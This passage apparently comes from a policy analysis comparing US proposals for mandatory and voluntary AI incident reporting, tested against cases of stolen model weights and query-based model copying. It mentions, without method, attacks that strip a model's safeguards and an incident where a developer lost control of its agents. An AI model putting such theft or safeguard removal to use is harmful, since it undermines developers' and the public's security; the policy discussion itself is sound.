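Ortega covers only systems that the public can use, which leaves out the unreleased model in the stolen-weights case. Arnold and Llerena want the law to concentrate on unreleased models, because developers usually use their most capable systems internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. They have the better argument on theft, because a thief gains most from a model that nobody else has.

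None of these duties would cover the employer in the email case, because it only uses an AI assistant. The proposal by Strauss and colleagues could, if the employer is a listed company and the loss is large. But it would leave out privately owned developers, which included OpenAI and Anthropic when the proposal was written. To cover them, Strauss and colleagues would reverse parts of a 2012 law that raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register with the SEC from 500 to 2,000 and stopped counting employees who received stock as pay. That would greatly change how American companies raise money, and it would be a slow way to get reports of attacks on AI.

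Voluntary systems can accept reports from people it would make little sense for a law to cover, such as the unpaid maintainer in the poisoned-package case. The Warner bill would let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics report both suspected and confirmed incidents. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would add voluntary reports to a mandatory system, with common minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its own sector.

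An open system has to recognise duplicate reports. Dixon and Frase found that the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023, or about five each. The Warner bill would have NIST give all reports of the same incident a single identifier, so that reports from ten companies that installed the same bad package would not look like ten separate attacks.

### What triggers a report

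The July FRONTIER Act adopted most of California's definition of a critical safety incident but removed the requirement of death or injury from the clauses on weights and loss of control. The duty to report stolen weights would begin once the developer had reason to believe someone had taken them. The revised definition would probably also have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

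Moran's bill goes further and would require a developer to report a failed attempt to steal weights if it judged that the attempt had a credible chance of success. The developer would also have to report near misses, meaning serious events that only luck or an outsider prevented. The near-miss clause would not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event. This excludes routine blocked attacks, but other companies might learn a lot from a defence that worked.

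The definitions in the voluntary and hybrid proposals fit model theft poorly. Dixon and Frase define an AI incident as harm linked to an AI system's behaviour, but a model can be stolen without behaving unusually. Croxton and colleagues want their hub to collect security breaches, but they would start with the OECD's definitions, which have the same problem. Either design would need an extra clause to cover attacks on AI.

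Ortega's trigger depends on a "national security case", in which a provider argues, with evidence, that a system is safe to release. Suppose the provider claims that the system cannot help a non-expert attack the power grid, then discovers that it is helping someone do so. The event weakens the claim, so the provider must report it. The provider does much of the work of defining incidents before release, so it needs less time to decide whether a later event counts as one.

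Nuclear regulation also covers failures of safeguards that have not led to an accident. In 2024 an American plant reported that a secondary containment building had been out of order for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. The theft of a released model's weights could likewise weaken a safety argument that relied on refusals and account monitoring, because the thief can remove both.

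A provider could reduce its reporting by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and require broad claims, such as a claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The amount of evidence needed to "weaken" a claim is also unsettled. A law could avoid both problems for theft by naming theft as a trigger for reporting, and keep Ortega's method for dangers that nobody can list in advance.

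Arnold and Llerena would base reporting triggers on how much a report is likely to change the government's understanding of risk. Regulators could drop a type of event once they understood it well. This principle is useful to officials writing rules, but a company's lawyers would struggle to apply it because they cannot know what will surprise the government. Regulators would therefore need the rulemaking power that Arnold and Llerena include in their proposal.

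Strauss and colleagues propose that harm to a company's business should trigger a report. Their examples of material incidents include systematic model failures, major outages and loss of access to an essential model supplied by another company, but not theft of a model. They collected 7,856 AI-related notices that listed companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025, and found that almost all concerned commercial or financial matters. Clearer guidance would probably lead companies to report some incidents they now omit, but the filings would still miss thefts that endanger the public more than shareholders.

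### How fast

Ortega's 24-hour deadline matches the one for American laboratories when an engineered organism escapes containment, while nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report. Fast reporting lets a government limit the damage. On 11 September 2001, for example, the aviation authority closed US airspace within an hour of the first crash. An extra two days would matter less after a model is stolen, because a government cannot recall it, though investigators could lose the thief's trail. In the poisoned-package case, even 24 hours would be slow, because more companies install the bad version every hour.

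Some proposals, like the EU's Code, allow an incomplete first report. Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice during an emergency and a full account once it is over, or sooner if officials ask. Under Moran's bill, a company would report what it knew and send updates. If the risk of serious harm were imminent or ongoing, it would have to report in less than seven days, by a deadline Commerce would set.

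In both House bills, the reporting period starts when the developer has reason to believe that a reportable event happened. Under the securities proposal, it would start only when the company decides that the event matters to investors. A company that took three weeks to decide could file almost a month after discovering an attack and still argue that it was on time. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the 72-hour deadline in the July FRONTIER Act replaced a 15-day deadline in an earlier proposal.

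### Who receives the reports

Croxton and colleagues chose NIST because it works closely with companies but does not punish them, much as NASA collects aviation reports for the regulator. They estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. By comparison, CISA's programme for the pending critical infrastructure rule received $73.9 million in fiscal 2024. NIST already receives more reports of software flaws than it can analyse, so without new money and staff the incident database could develop a similar backlog.

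Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports, write the rules and license the private bodies that check developers. The Under Secretary would have more power to act than NIST has, but developers would be more guarded in their reports. The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue developers that broke its rules.

Moran's bill would require Commerce to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Congress might then act sooner, but more people would know about a weakness the developer had not yet fixed. A short summary that leaves out the method of attack would give Congress what it needs.

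The critical infrastructure proposal would make CISA the lead agency. Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designation gives a sector access to federal threat intelligence and help with incidents, often for free. According to ARI, CISA's tests for designation include whether disrupting the sector would be debilitating and whether existing rules leave a gap. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds such a gap for data centres, because no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them.

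Designation would clarify that AI developers come under CISA's 72-hour rule when it takes effect, though large ones probably count as information technology companies already. It would not itself require anyone to report. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson to expect agencies to fight over which of them leads. The better reason for designation is the help it would bring companies, which are more likely to call an agency that can send them useful intelligence.

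### What becomes public

The Warner bill would have NIST run a public database of incidents, built from voluntary reports and public sources. NIST would give priority to severe incidents and to those involving AI systems that are widely used or part of critical infrastructure. Entries could identify those affected only with their consent. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, but the U.S. Senate text has no such requirement for security incidents. It should, because entries on security incidents are more likely to reveal a flaw that attackers can still exploit.

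The July FRONTIER Act provides for anonymised, aggregated information to be published yearly from January 2028. Moran's bill requires no publication, so outsiders could not tell whether developers were reporting at all. The securities filing would be public immediately and would name the company, but it would be written for investors. Of these designs, only the Warner database would routinely give researchers individual cases without identifying the victim.

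Croxton and colleagues would reward contributors for letting the hub share redacted versions of their reports. These contributors could see others' reports earlier or in more detail. In the earlier example, where reporting gave a company a benefit of 1 at a cost of 3, this access would have to be worth more than 2 for the company to report voluntarily. It might be worth that much to a developer that expects attacks like those on its rivals, but probably not to a small business with one chatbot.

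The Warner bill would also reform the vulnerability catalogues. CISA and NIST would have 180 days to start fitting AI flaws into CVE and the National Vulnerability Database as far as practicable, and to identify flaws that do not fit and design separate procedures for them. NIST would have to start using advanced AI to describe new records, which could help reduce its backlog if people check the results. Other agencies would review whether the government's process for deciding which flaws to keep secret can handle AI flaws.

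### What protects the person or company reporting

Moran's bill offers companies the strongest protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or obtain it through a lawsuit, except to enforce the reporting duty. The report would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Victims could still sue using other evidence.

The bill also forbids any government from using the information to regulate the developer. Taken literally, this conflicts with Ortega's design, in which the agency studies an incident and then orders security improvements. Moran's bill makes an exception for responding to risks to national security or public safety, which might be broad enough to allow such an order. Congress should settle this in the text, because otherwise a company would learn how far it was protected only after it had reported.

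Voluntary reports to NIST under the Warner bill would be exempt from freedom-of-information law, and companies would keep their trade secret protection and legal privileges. The bill would protect companies from lawsuits only under a separate pilot programme, in which the NSA would exchange threat information with AI companies that serve federal agencies. A company that reported only to NIST would not get that protection, so its lawyers would have a reason to advise against reporting.

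Employees who report incidents also need protection. Croxton and colleagues would bar employers from retaliating against staff who report credible threats. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. That bill let members of the public report incidents, and presumably employees too, but employees would risk dismissal. This risk matters because staff may be the only people able to reveal a hidden theft of model weights.

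### What the recipient can do

The Warner bill would give NIST no power to require or investigate incident reports, so developers would not have to tell the government if a model were stolen. But the bill would fine developers at least $100,000 a day for releasing a frontier model without giving the NSA access to it 21 days earlier.

Moran's bill would let Commerce subpoena witnesses, inspect records and fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. Hiding a theft for 100 days past the deadline could therefore cost $200 million. Even if Commerce discovered only one hidden theft in ten, the expected fine could still be $20 million, which makes concealment far less attractive than under Illinois's law. However, the House text grants these powers for checking compliance with the reporting duty, so Commerce could find out whether a developer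 had reported a theft on time but might lack the power to investigate how the thief got in.

The agency Ortega proposes could investigate the cause of an incident, with access to documents and the AI system. It could then require every relevant provider to improve its security. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, for example, the regulator started a research programme that led to new fire safety rules in 1980. Dixon and Frase would instead have an independent board investigate and recommend improvements. Developers might speak more freely to a board that cannot regulate them, but they could also ignore its advice.

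The MONITOR Act's licensing system might strengthen reporting too, because a developer that hid a theft would risk losing approval for its next model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes another bill, co-sponsored by Moran, that would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model shut down. A shutdown order could stop a hijacked service, but it would not affect a stolen copy of the weights.

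### Two attacks under three designs

The table assumes that all three systems are running and that Commerce has designated the developer and its model under Moran's bill. In each case the developer confirms the attack on a Monday.

| Attack and design | Who knows after one day | After one week | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, Warner bill | The developer | NIST, if the developer tells it | The public, if the developer reported and NIST published an anonymised entry |
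| Stolen weights, Moran bill | The developer, and Commerce if its rules require faster notice | Commerce and any agencies it informs | Congressional leaders too, but not the public |
| Stolen weights, securities filing | The developer | Everyone, if the developer is listed and quickly judges the theft material | Everyone, in the same circumstances |
| Copying, Warner bill | The developer | NIST, the NSA or other developers, if the developer shares the evidence | The public, if NIST published an anonymised entry |
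| Copying, Moran bill | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless Commerce adds copying to the duty |
| Copying, securities filing | The developer | Probably only the developer | Everyone, if a listed developer found the loss material |

In the stolen-weights case, the developer spends Monday and Tuesday closing the intruder's route and checking what else is missing. A private developer does not have to file a report, but a listed one does if it decides that the theft was material. Its filing is due on Friday if it decides on Monday, or the following Wednesday if it decides on Thursday. Investors and competitors then learn that a theft took place, though not necessarily how.

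Under Moran's bill, the developer must send Commerce a report by the second Monday, identifying the suspected thief, the method and the security failure if it knows them. If the report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, congressional leaders must be told by Wednesday. Otherwise, they must be told within 30 days of Commerce receiving a follow-up report. The bill allows Commerce to use the information to prevent a risk but does not require it to warn other developers. This is the bill's most serious omission, because a competitor with the same weakness could have its own model stolen before it learns of the first theft.

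The Warner bill never requires a developer to report a theft. The developer might report it anyway, because it wants to help or expects the theft to leak. If it doesn't, the theft stays secret unless a journalist or an employee reveals it.

The Warner bill handles the copying case better. Its definition of threat information for the NSA programme includes foreign efforts to extract a model's abilities without permission. A developer that serves a federal agency could show other participants the fraudulent accounts within days, and they could look for the same payment methods and query patterns. But the definition covers only efforts by foreign adversary governments and entities they control or direct. In the first week, a developer may not know whether the copier is one of these or a private company acting for itself.

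Moran's bill would not require a developer to report that someone had copied its model through queries, because the copier has obtained the model's answers and not its weights. The Commerce Department could add such copying by regulation if the copying related to serious harm to national security or public safety. Copying a model to remove its safeguards might meet that condition, but the developer can seldom tell a copier's purpose from the queries.
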